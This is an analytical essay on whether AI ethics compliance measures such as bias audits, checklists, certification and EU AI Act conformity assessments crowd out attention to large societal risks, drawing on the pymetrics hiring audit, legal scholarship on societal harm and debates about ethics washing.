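# Whether compliance measures in AI ethics crowd out attention to large societal risks

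## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

AI ethics covers both the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence and the practical work of getting companies and public bodies to act accordingly. Much of that practical work consists of compliance measures, which are procedures such as checklists, audits or certification whose completion counts as meeting an ethical or legal duty. Most of these measures deal with narrow harms, meaning harms to identifiable people from one system, such as a biased hiring decision. Critics object that the measures do not cover AI's largest effects on society, and some add that they draw attention away from those effects.

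### A hiring tool that passed its audit

The startup pymetrics sold employers a screening system in which job applicants played a dozen or more short computer games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. A model trained on the gameplay of the employer's own staff then classified each applicant as recommended or not recommended. Before a model's release, the data scientist who built it had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second data scientist reviewed the answers.

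In summer 2020 a team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics' tool. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they read the source code and tried to get a biased model past the company's tests with doctored data. They could not, and concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. The standard was the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines, under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the rate for the most selected group. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of that rule. They also did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, and their remit did not cover applicants who are screened by pymetrics at one employer after another.

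*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later studied applicants in that position. It used records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened by pymetrics models. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% at all ten, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models had decided independently. No employer chose to shut these people out, and discrimination law offers them little protection because the people every model rejects need not share a race, sex or age.

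The tests had also missed narrow harm. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, which comfortably satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions showed a statistically significant breach of the rule, to the disadvantage of Black applicants. The 2020 auditors had examined the company's pre-release tests, which used a reference group of past players, but not the later results among real applicants.

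It is unclear how bad the wider pattern is. Most people in the records applied only once, and every applicant in the simulation won a recommendation from at least 52 of 495 models. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the rejected applicants were. There is also a philosophical difficulty, because in the version of the complaint that *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines, excluded applicants can reasonably reject a shared algorithm only if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than move it onto other people.

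### What the measures are and what a pass means

The loosest kind of compliance measure is a set of ethics guidelines with self-assessment. An organisation adopts principles such as fairness and transparency, and its own staff judge how well a system meets them, so a pass is their opinion of their own work. A checklist replaces this general judgement with fixed questions, usually for the people who build the system. A system passes once someone has answered every question and, at a company with a review step like that of pymetrics, a colleague has accepted the answers.

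A bias audit tests whether a system's decisions favour some demographic groups over others. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at least calculate selection or scoring rates and compare them across sex and race or ethnicity, separately and in combination. The law requires no particular action based on the results, so an employer with poor figures can comply by publishing a summary and giving the required notices, though other discrimination laws still apply. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* reviews early hiring audits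 and concludes that auditing will not produce accountability by itself.

Certification tests the organisation rather than the AI system. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and accredited firms such as BSI check organisations against it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, governs the certifiers. The certificate announced by the software company Workday (2025) covered its AI governance programme as a whole. Certification is evidence of orderly management, but it doesn't show how any one product affects the people who encounter it, and even less how all such products affect people together.

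The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to undergo a conformity assessment before sale. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes these systems as posing serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and gives CV-sorting software as an example. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, Article 43 lets providers do the assessment themselves. The procedure, reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*, ends with a declaration that the provider makes "on its sole responsibility". Providers that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, only one such standard existed by October 2026, and legislators had postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027.

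### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and classifies the harms of AI by whose interest suffers. If a biased facial-recognition system leads its operator to discriminate against people of colour, each person treated wrongly suffers individual harm, and collective harm is the sum of those harms across the group. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone holds. In this example, it is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which even people the system never scans share. Everyone also has an interest in fair elections and the rule of law. Smuha argues that legal remedies that depend on an injured individual tend to miss damage to such shared interests.

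The boundary between collective and societal harm is unclear. Jun-E Tan, writing on a London School of Economics blog, finds that Smuha's distinction needs clarification and proposes picturing society as a network. Individual and collective harms affect the dots, which are people, while societal harm affects the lines between them, such as trust between communities. Societal harm can therefore damage a tie between two people even if neither has been harmed directly. The hiring case is hard to classify under this distinction. The applicants whom every model rejected, counted one by one, are a collective harm. Their rejection is a societal harm only if we also hold that everyone has a stake in a labour market that offers more than one way in.

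A "large societal risk" is the chance of a societal harm or a catastrophe on a wide scale, whether it builds up slowly or strikes at once. Other harms are "narrow" in reach, but they can still be severe, and many people who work on them would object to calling them minor. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations if they had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group for the positions that breached the four-fifths rule. Long unemployment does lasting damage to health and income. Narrow harms also add up. Smuha observes that societal harm typically comes from a widely repeated practice rather than a single use, so correcting biased systems one at a time may be part of the remedy for the larger harm.

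Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is a real possibility will answer that even thousands of lost recommendations matter little by comparison. That answer weighs a documented harm against an uncertain one, and people who doubt that a catastrophe is likely argue that warnings about it are the distraction. Tan notes that some critics dismiss these warnings as hype and want policymakers to stay focused on the harms of systems now in use. Researchers can test whether attention moves from one problem to the other without deciding which matters more. They need to decide that only when judging whether the shift is a loss.

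### Two claims, not one

The complaint about compliance measures contains two claims. The first, insufficiency, is that the measures leave large societal risks unaddressed. The second, crowding out, is that attention to those risks, or support for dealing with them, is lower than it would have been without the measures.

Insufficiency is a matter of coverage, and a reader can test much of it by comparing what a procedure examines with what could go wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of "planet-centered" AI, gives an example from farming. Drones that cut pesticide use succeed by the measure assessors use, the amount of chemicals on a field. But few smallholders have access to the drones, so the technology speeds the shift towards large single-crop farms, where heavy pesticide use is typical. Environmental measurements of individual fields would not detect this shift. A single gap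 of this sort proves little. Insufficiency becomes a serious charge when no other law, institution or procedure covers what the compliance measures omit.

Crowding out is a causal claim, and it can be true or false regardless of the answer to the question about coverage. The invented cases in the table show all four combinations.

| | Attention to large risks is lower than it would have been | Attention is the same or higher |
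|---|---|---|
| **The measures leave large risks unaddressed** | A parliament passes a bias-audit law, considers AI dealt with and drops a bill on election manipulation. | The parliament passes the same law, and the election bill goes ahead on schedule. |
| **The measures address large risks** | Developers must assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The rule works, and voters stop asking about them. | The same rule works, and the published assessments keep voters interested. |

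The bottom-left case may be no cause for regret, since people can reasonably worry less about a danger that has shrunk. The top-left case is the damaging one, because attention falls and the danger does not. The pymetrics audit is evidence only of insufficiency. If anything, the company's later conduct is evidence against crowding out. After paying for an audit of the narrow question, it gave Bommasani and colleagues the records that exposed the wider pattern, with no right to veto their findings. One company's openness is weak evidence, but it shows that a narrow check and a broad inquiry can coexist.

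### What could be displaced

"Attention" is a loose word for at least five things that a compliance measure might use up or weaken:

- Public concern. People may worry less about AI once they hear that auditors are checking it.
- Political demand for rules. Modest voluntary action can weaken the demand for strict public rules, an effect known as preemption. Some companies may intend it, which is one reason why critics speak of ethics washing, a show of commitment to ethics without conduct to match.
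- Lawmakers' time. EU legislators reopened the AI Act in 2026, less than two years after its publication, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late.
- Company staff and budgets. Pymetrics could have automated much of its checklist and deliberately kept it manual, so that every model takes up the time of two data scientists.
- Research effort, including journal space, grants and the choices of doctoral students.

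Compliance measures can crowd out attention to large risks only if both draw on a scarce resource, and some resources are scarcer than others. A parliamentary committee has a fixed number of sitting days, but a company can hire more people, and a new field can attract researchers who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated to AI. Concern may not be fixed either. A person who learns that a hiring tool is biased may become more suspicious of AI in elections, which would be crowding in. Even when a resource is fixed, crowding out occurs only if someone would likely have used it to address large risks. Data scientists at a screening company who spend hours on a checklist would probably have spent them building more screening models.

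### Why a test needs a comparison

A simple count of articles before and after a law is weak evidence in either direction, because nobody can observe how many would have appeared without the law. Suppose that newspapers print 100 articles on AI and election manipulation in the year before a bias-audit law and 150 in the year after. If new technology would have pushed the number to 200 without the law, the law crowded out 50 articles. If the number would have reached only 120, the law added 30. The count is weaker still as evidence because the same scandal can prompt both a new law and a burst of wider worry.

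The hiring study shows what a usable comparison involves. Of the applicants who applied for four positions, pymetrics models rejected 10% from all four. Some applicants would be rejected everywhere by chance, so this figure needs a baseline. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and four independent decisions at that rate would reject about 3% of applicants from every position (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues calculated the baseline more accurately, using each position's actual rejection rate. They then checked their method against an earlier experiment, in which researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and found that the independent baseline fitted the results well. Doubts remain because that experiment covered only entry-level jobs and an unknown mixture of human and automated screening.

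Evidence on crowding out has to meet the same demand, and some kinds meet it better than others. Legal analysis can show which harms a measure leaves out. Randomised experiments can show whether a modest measure changes what people support or worry about in the short run. Counts of papers, debates and poll answers can show whether attention to two problems rises and falls together. Records of rules in operation can show what compliance produces in practice. Case reports can show how displacement happens inside one organisation, but not how often it happens.

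## Legal analysis of the harms that compliance measures miss

The argument that compliance measures are insufficient comes mainly from legal scholars. EU law relies largely on private enforcement, meaning lawsuits by the people harmed, to address harm from AI. Smuha objects that these remedies for injured individuals miss damage to shared interests.

### Harm without a claimant

Suppose a social media platform has 20 million adult users in one country. Shortly before an election, it lawfully changes its ranking formula to favour posts that keep people scrolling. Campaign news then appears lower in the feed, and as a result 0.5% of the users stay home on election day when they would otherwise have voted. That is 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election, yet none of them can show damage or point to a rule that the platform broke.

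Smuha describes three obstacles that keep harms of this kind out of court. One, the "knowledge gap problem", is that people seldom know how a system works, or even that someone is using it on them, and can rarely prove what it did. Suppose that 6 million of the platform's users did not vote, including the 100,000 who would have voted under the old ranking. The chance that the new ranking made the difference for any one non-voter is 100,000 in 6 million, or about 1.7%. Many civil courts require a cause to be at least more likely than not. If the platform could match accounts to voting records, it could detect the effect by keeping the old ranking for a random 200,000 users and comparing their turnout with that of the other users (about 70.5% against 70%). Nobody else could do this without the platform's help.

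Even a user who somehow learned the truth would have little reason to sue, because the harm to one person is too small to justify the cost of a case. This is called the "threshold problem". Someone who missed one election has lost no money. The larger harm is that the ranking change altered the election result. This equally affects people who did vote and people who have never opened the app, but they have no individual injury to bring to court.

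The users also consented to the platform's terms and may well prefer the new feed. Smuha calls it the "egocentrism problem" when people waive a protection in exchange for a personal benefit, which also makes it harder for anyone else to invoke the right on their behalf. Their consent does not protect third parties, because a company can use one person's data to target another who never shared anything similar, as the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen has pointed out.

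Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, describe what happened when the US government began using the facial identification service ID.me for unemployment benefits. The software did not recognise Bill Baine, who went without benefits for months. A journalist eventually guessed that his internet connection was to blame, and Baine got approved using a library computer in another town. In the three weeks after the switch to ID.me, the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40%. Some of those no longer receiving benefits were presumably fraudsters, but solving Baine's problem left it unclear how many were in genuine need.

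Individual rights can sometimes protect a shared interest. In the *Urgenda* case of 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights to uphold an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions. Smuha accepts the example but doubts that it generalises, since courts usually still require proof of individual harm. That proof is harder to find with AI because the damage may appear years later and have many contributors. One firm may build a component, another may combine it with others, and hundreds of organisations may use the result.

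### Lawful effects that add up

Sweden's National Board of Trade, in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), takes up Smuha's idea from the side of the regulator. The Board is a government agency that deals with foreign trade and the EU's internal market. It looks at AI products that comply with the law and asks which EU rules would apply to their combined effects on a population. It sorts those effects into three overlapping dimensions:

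- Informational risks concern what circulates and who controls it. A shopping site's recommender system might amplify misleading reviews for some sellers and push their competitors down the page.
- Cognitive risks concern how people interpret information over the long term. Groups that rely on different AI-curated sources may stop agreeing on what counts as evidence.
- Behavioural risks concern the steering of choices. A system that learns that urgent offers get clicks may show an impulsive shopper more and more "buy now, pay later" deals and fewer comparisons of long-term cost.

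The main EU laws apply under conditions that such effects tend not to meet. The General Product Safety Regulation can cover psychological harm, but in practice only when it is concrete, immediate and attributable to a product. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm, and its strictest duties apply to listed high-risk uses. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users to assess their risks to society, so the platform in the invented case, with 20 million users, would be too small. According to the National Board of Trade, the Act also sets no enforceable threshold at which a regulator must respond to a slow, lawful erosion of public debate. In the Board's illustration, one recommendation does no harm, but a million that push a population the same way may. Market surveillance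 bodies oversee products and platform regulators oversee services, but no authority has a clear mandate to act on societal risks.

The Board's argument about the law is stronger than its argument about the size of the problem. It cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users that measured an effect on political participation, and holds that it remains open whether such effects are large and lasting enough to need regulation. It also concedes that researchers still dispute how much filter bubbles matter. If the effects turn out to be small, the gap in the law still exists but isn't very important.

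Some of the gap may also be deliberate, or at least a consequence of protecting free expression. One of the National Board of Trade's examples of a filter bubble is a feed that mostly surfaces content claiming that EU digital regulation suppresses innovation. The Board sees the risk in the one-sided stream, not in any single article. Still, an authority that policed such streams would have to decide how much criticism of its own rules to allow. Thomas and Bartolo similarly worry that governments can use laws against disinformation to silence dissent, although they do not think that leaving the decision to American technology companies is any better. In the Board's comparison, China does regulate algorithmic influence as a risk to society, but through a degree of state control that the Board considers incompatible with democratic values.

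The National Board of Trade proposes no new legislation, partly because behavioural harm is difficult to define, prove and attribute, and partly because the EU already has laws it can use, including rules on political advertising and unfair commercial practices. The Board wants regulators to treat recommender systems and addictive design as core risks under the Digital Services Act and to enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulation consistently. It also wants supervisors to have better access to company data. Any new measure would first have to pass an impact assessment showing that its effects can be measured, which would be hard to do at present. The Board's position is somewhat inconsistent, because it also wants legislation on products and services to recognise collective societal risk as a distinct category, which seems hard to do without amending existing law.

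### Audits as a starting point

*Against AI Half Measures*, by the American legal scholars Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, makes a broader complaint about four popular approaches to AI policy: transparency, technical fixes such as reducing bias, voluntary ethical standards, and giving individuals more control over their data. The usual instruments are audits, assessments and certifications, which the article describes as a necessary start but too weak to govern AI without substantive rules. Substantive rules limit what a company may do, unlike procedural rules, which prescribe the steps it must take first.

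Hartzog and colleagues' argument about bias is central to the claim that compliance measures are insufficient. Even a system that works equally well for every group can be used to manipulate or dominate people, and they think accuracy may make it more dangerous by making it more attractive to those who would abuse it. For example, facial recognition software that recognises all faces equally well would pass a fairness test and give the police a better surveillance tool, but passing the test doesn't settle whether the police should have that tool at all.

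Some of the laws discussed require very little even on bias. California's Assembly Bill 302, enacted in 2023, requires an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. The inventory must describe the measures in place to reduce the risk of biased decisions, "if any", so an agency with no such measures can comply by reporting that it has none.

Hartzog and colleagues do not want to abolish these tools. They call transparency and bias reduction "foundational and stackable", meaning that lawmakers can usefully build stronger rules on them. They class unenforceable ethics codes as simply ineffective. The stronger rules they propose include duties of loyalty and care towards the people a system affects, design requirements, outright bans, and a right for individuals to sue. The right to sue would run into all three of Smuha's obstacles unless the law let people sue without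 proving injury. A ban would avoid them because a regulator can enforce it before anyone is harmed.

The main evidence for the article's pessimism is the history of privacy law. According to the article, companies turned procedural checks into box-ticking and kept their business models. The precedent is relevant, and the authors know the field well, but it shows only that weak procedures failed in one area. It does not show that substantive rules would have done better there, or that stronger procedures would fail for AI.

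### Coverage and consequences

Smuha's three obstacles concern lawsuits, but a compliance measure does not need a claimant. An auditor who compares selection rates across thousands of job applicants can find a pattern that no single applicant could see, even if none of them lost enough to justify going to court. Audits therefore already avoid the knowledge gap and the threshold problem for the harms they examine, but most examine only narrow harms.

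Smuha takes these remedies from environmental law, which has long dealt with damage that builds up slowly and that no single victim can easily prove. EU law requires an environmental impact assessment before the authorities approve a project likely to have significant effects, and members of the public can comment without showing that the project threatens them personally. The European Environment Agency publishes independent information on the state of the environment. Under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, anyone can request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, take part in decisions, and challenge those that break the rules.

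In rough outline, the scheme would require a public administration to publish an assessment of the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before using AI in its decisions. Anyone could comment on the assessment. If the project went ahead, the system would have to meet set standards, and independent auditors could inspect it. A public agency would track the effects of many such systems over time. Any member of society could challenge a decision that skipped the assessment and would not have to prove individual harm.

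The assessment is a compliance measure, as are the audits and certificates that Smuha would let organisations use to show that they meet the standards, though Smuha warns that algorithmic auditing has limits. The monitoring agency and the right to sue are not compliance measures, but the scheme as a whole depends on procedures that organisations must complete. The National Board of Trade likewise suggests assessing behavioural risks in advance, and offers EU chemicals law as a precedent for widening what a procedure covers. Early chemicals law dealt with single substances and isolated hazards, while the later REACH regulation addresses combined risks across a chemical's uses and life cycle. On this evidence, the problem is what the measures cover rather than compliance itself.

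Legal coverage of AI has also widened. Smuha criticised the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act for judging each system in isolation, ignoring cumulative effects, and giving citizens no right to complain to a supervisory authority. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain, and its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence elections. That entry would probably not cover the ranking change in the invented case, because the platform intended only to keep people scrolling and had no aim regarding the vote.

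Widening the coverage would make assessment harder, because damage to the rule of law, unlike an oil spill, is neither visible nor measurable. An assessor without verifiable criteria can pass almost anything. Smuha suggests breaking such interests into measurable parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index, but does not examine how well the environmental procedures have worked in practice. Hartzog and colleagues' objection would also still apply. An assessment of effects on democracy that obliges nobody to alter or withdraw a system is a half measure, like New York's audit law, which prescribes no response to a bad result.

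### Whether narrow harms feed large ones

People who make the insufficiency claim usually treat narrow harms and large risks as separate problems. One reply is that they are linked, so work on the harms is also work on the risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make this argument about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to it, but need not be an existential threat itself. War between great powers is the standard example.

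Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several routes from the AI of 2022 to catastrophe. Recommender systems spread misinformation and deepen political division, which makes it harder to pass laws on any serious danger or get a population to cooperate in a pandemic. Surveillance technology makes a stable repressive regime more feasible. Rivalry between states over AI encourages developers to cut corners on safety and raises the chance of nuclear or biological war. They find that tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk they consider, while surveillance of citizens affects one. They call such comparisons speculative because their map of these routes contains no probabilities.

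That map does not include biased hiring. The harms it links to catastrophe are mostly harms to public debate, political institutions and relations between states, which the usual compliance measures hardly examine. The link therefore helps defenders of compliance measures less than it first appears to, because it shows that present-day AI matters for catastrophic risk but not that a bias audit reduces that risk.

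Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an "accumulative" risk to which a wider range of harms can contribute. Smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening society's resilience until a trigger it could once have withstood causes a collapse. The more familiar "decisive" risk is that a superintelligent system takes some abrupt action from which humanity cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's illustration of accumulative risk, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations, including discriminatory profiling, have left institutions weak and people distrustful. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers efforts to restore order, governments are too absorbed in their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

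One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, and acknowledges that simulations have yet to substantiate the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one, but that does not make the two equally likely.

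If the accumulative view is right, time spent on measures that really reduce manipulation or restore trust in public services also helps prevent catastrophe. But existing measures may not be enough, because every system in a country could pass its own audit while their combined strain on society kept growing. Kasirzadeh therefore calls for a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

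If the view is wrong, and the danger is a single advanced system that escapes control, fairer hiring software will not prevent it. That danger calls for separate measures, such as international monitoring of advanced AI development, which Kasirzadeh likens to controls on nuclear weapons. Any attention that compliance measures took from those measures would then be lost without reducing the danger. Kasirzadeh regards both paths as possible and wants both kinds of governance. The link to larger risks probably holds for some harms and not for others, in which case each compliance measure needs its own argument about which larger risk it reduces and how.

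### From a gap in the law to a loss of attention

None of this legal work shows that compliance measures crowd anything out, though some of it makes the claim. Hartzog and colleagues warn that half measures can give the impression that lawmakers have done enough, and that ethical principles can delay real rules, but they don't estimate what lawmakers would have done otherwise. One of their own examples suggests the opposite. Connecticut set up a working group on AI, the kind of committee in which, according to the article, reform generally stalls, and the group's work contributed to a bill on high-risk systems that passed the state Senate in April 2024. They call this an exception, but a reader can't tell whether it is one without knowing which other states would have legislated if they had not set up task forces.

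Thomas and Bartolo suggest that displacement might occur because the solutions people have in mind limit the problems they recognise. Their example comes from work by Trish Greenhalgh and colleagues on why Western leaders were slow to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air. Hand-washing fitted the idea of individual responsibility, while clean indoor air required collective action. By analogy, an official equipped with bias audits might come to see AI mainly as a source of bias. This is plausible, but an analysis of statutes cannot test a claim about how officials think.

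## The critiques of ethics washing and checklists, and the replies

A wider literature on AI ethics centers on the claim that legal scholars make in passing. Its writers accuse companies and governments of using ethics for show, and many add that this draws attention away from law and politics.

### What ethics washing means

The term "ethics washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company advertises environmental commitments that it doesn't act on. Published definitions vary, but in all of them an organisation signals a commitment to ethics, for example by publishing principles or publicising the experts it consults, and its behaviour or intentions don't match the signal. A company that behaves badly without advertising its ethics isn't ethics washing, though it may be worse.

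Some definitions of ethics washing are based on behaviour, where an organisation exaggerates what it does or fails to do what its stated principles require. Others are based on intentions, where it publishes principles to get good publicity or head off regulation. A definition based on behaviour is more useful to journalists and regulators, because outsiders can compare conduct with promises but can rarely prove a motive. They also don't have to decide which ethical theory is correct, since the organisation has set the standard itself. They still have to judge how large a gap between promises and conduct is too large.

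Company ethics offices show how such a judgement might work. An office is symbolic if the company could close it and carry on as before. It has power if other departments depend on its decisions, few others could do its work, and it handles uncertainties that matter to the business, such as how regulators will react to a product. Google's external advisory council on AI, which the company dissolved within days of announcing it, could only have given advice that product teams were free to ignore.

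Even a powerful office can be part of ethics washing. It might waive its reviews whenever a deadline is close, or cover only some of the values that the company advertises. For instance, it could reliably make systems easier to explain but have no capacity to deal with anything else. A narrow compliance measure has similar gaps, but a company that says only that its hiring tool passed a bias audit is not ethics washing, however much the audit leaves out. The insufficiency claim can therefore be true of a completely honest company.

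Ethics washing also does not imply crowding out. A company can break its promises without reducing anyone's attention to other issues. Only the definitions that mention heading off regulation involve displacement, and they describe what the company hopes for, since legislators may still pass the law it published principles to avoid.

### Ethics as an alternative to regulation

*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) argues that ethics initiatives let policymakers act on technology without passing a law. Policymakers agree that something must be done, but not on what. The initiatives also lend meaning to self-regulation already under way. Governments unable or unwilling to regulate can present ethics as their policy, and companies can treat a framework meant to go beyond the law as a chance to ignore it. Wagner recalls a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's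 ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company acted, but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

Wagner's main policy example is the European Commission's 2018 plan to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply call for its implementation. Rights restated as ethical guidance give nobody a claim in court. The Commission threatened stricter rules but didn't specify what would trigger them. Wagner finds it odd that companies would probably have to violate the guidance often and publicly before it became binding.

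The Commission proposed binding law in 2021, so in this case ethics did not provide a permanent escape from regulation. The guidelines may have delayed the law, weakened it or helped officials write it, and the sequence of events alone can't show which.

Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, hold that corporate ethics boards exist for a political reason and succeed if they prevent legal regulation or reduce its scope. They also give examples of distraction. People debate the "trolley problem" (whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone) instead of asking why Uber may test poorly developed cars on public roads. They add that policymakers seem more worried that artificial general intelligence will take over the world than about the machine learning that courts and police already use.

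The second of these examples reverses the complaint that bias audits crowd out concern about catastrophe. Tafani makes both accusations in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, describing work on algorithmic fairness as a distraction from legal regulation and "science fiction" as a substitute for public debate about structural injustice. These writers may be right about what deserves attention, but they do not show where the attention would otherwise have gone. For example, someone who enjoys trolley problems might never have thought about the licensing of test vehicles anyway.

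Maciej Kuziemski, in a 2020 commentary for Project Syndicate, argues that voluntary ethics distracts policymakers, weakens the state's ability to regulate and bypasses democracy. As evidence of distraction, Kuziemski cites a Harvard review of about 50 sets of AI principles, which found that they converge on eight themes, including privacy, fairness and transparency, and notes that imbalances of power and climate change are missing. On the state's ability to regulate, the commentary suggests that the European Commission damaged its credibility with guidelines that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group that wrote them, dismissed as whitewashing. Kuziemski also objects that talk of "trustworthy AI" assumes an agreement about values that does not exist. On this view, experts then privately settle questions that citizens and their representatives ought to debate, and companies can appear responsible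 while the law remains lax.

The Harvard review shows only what the principles omit. Kuziemski's own account of the turn to ethics weakens the claim that it was a distraction. In that account, governments wanted to limit the harms of AI but also wanted the savings it promised, and this stalemate pushed the debate towards voluntary standards. If so, the ethics initiatives resulted from an existing reluctance to legislate, and without them the same governments might have done nothing.

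The escape argument applies only to voluntary measures, but New York's requirement for bias audits and the EU's conformity assessments are themselves regulation. Someone who thinks these crowd out better rules would have to argue instead that a weak law reduces the desire for a strong one.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that technology companies misuse ethics but thinks the companies' critics have overreacted. Bietti uses "ethics bashing" to mean equating ethics with ethics boards or self-regulation schemes. People who do this see moral philosophy as a façade for bad behaviour, a rival to political organising, or an academic exercise with no bearing on practice. Bietti instead describes ethics as a form of inquiry that people can use to compare policies and question any existing arrangement. It does not favour self-regulation, and people can use it to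 argue against a company regulating itself.

This reply applies to Biopolitical Philosophy's blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), which describes the history of professional philosophy as largely a history of "sell-outs" who defend the rich and powerful. Even if that is accurate, calling someone a sell-out is a moral judgement, so the post relies on the kind of reasoning practised by the philosophers it condemns.

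Bietti's reply succeeds against the view that ethics is worthless, but it doesn't refute the political argument that companies use the word "ethics" to keep legislators away. A person can accept that argument and still value moral philosophy, as Wagner does. Wagner describes ethics as an escape, but in the same chapter he says that it is more than a way to evade the law, and he lists minimum conditions for taking an ethics framework seriously. The organisation must involve the people concerned early and regularly, accept independent outside oversight, explain its decisions, and justify choosing some values over others. It must not substitute ethics for fundamental rights, and it must state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

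Delacroix and Wagner go further and reject the idea that ethics and regulation are in a zero-sum competition for control. They want professional institutions for people who work with data, modeled on British healthcare, where professional ethics and legal rules have long influenced each other. So two of the writers who describe ethics as a distraction also think it could strengthen regulation with the right institutions.

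### The charge that principles are useless

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) criticizes published ethical principles on three grounds. First, they are meaningless because words like "fairness" and "sustainability" can cover almost anything; even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. Second, they are isolated because the companies that build AI and the degree courses that train engineers leave little room for ethics. A survey of 12 Australian university curricula found that they covered professionalism but neglected technology's effects on society. Third, they are toothless because there is no penalty for ignoring them.

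Munn also cites research on whether principles change behaviour. In one experiment, researchers told software developers and students to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Their decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. In interviews at five companies developing AI, every respondent called ethics important but said their development practices did not take it into account.

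Defenders of guidelines answer the complaint about meaning by noting that a guideline can combine broad principles with detailed requirements. One set, derived from a large survey of earlier guidelines, contains more than 70 such requirements, including duties to define who is responsible for privacy and to assess bias in the input data. Defenders add that some vagueness is unavoidable, because reasonable measures of fairness conflict when two groups differ in how often an outcome occurs and nobody can predict it perfectly.

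Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. In each of two groups of 100 applicants, the model catches 80% of future defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. By these two measures it treats the groups alike, but 50 people in the first group would default and only 20 in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
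| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of reliable borrowers flagged wrongly | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged. The bank could equalise that rate between the groups only by making the model less accurate for one of them or by giving up equality on another measure. No definition of fairness written in advance for every system could settle which measure matters most. Guidelines are still limited but not meaningless, because they can require the bank to choose a measure, give its reasons and tell the people affected.

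The defenders concede that guidelines alone have no means of enforcement, and say that enforcement is a job for law or the market. They compare guidelines to the CE mark, which manufacturers of many products apply themselves to declare that the products meet EU standards. But the mark is credible largely because authorities can remove falsely marked products from sale, so the comparison supports the defenders' case less than they want.

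*In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* grants that principles are a poor starting point for writing detailed rules, but argues that they can still shape a profession's culture, so that its members accept binding rules more readily when these arrive. If so, principles support regulation rather than crowd it out. The experiment on the code of ethics is some evidence against this view, though a single instruction is a weak test because such a culture would take years to form.

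Munn also argues explicitly that principles crowd out more effective work. "In a zero-sum world", money and people that go into principles are unavailable for that work, which in Munn's view makes the principles dangerous as well as useless. Munn gives no figures to show that these resources are fixed or that the people could move to the other work. An academic philosopher on an advisory panel might have been useful in a campaign for legislation, but probably not in a technical audit team.

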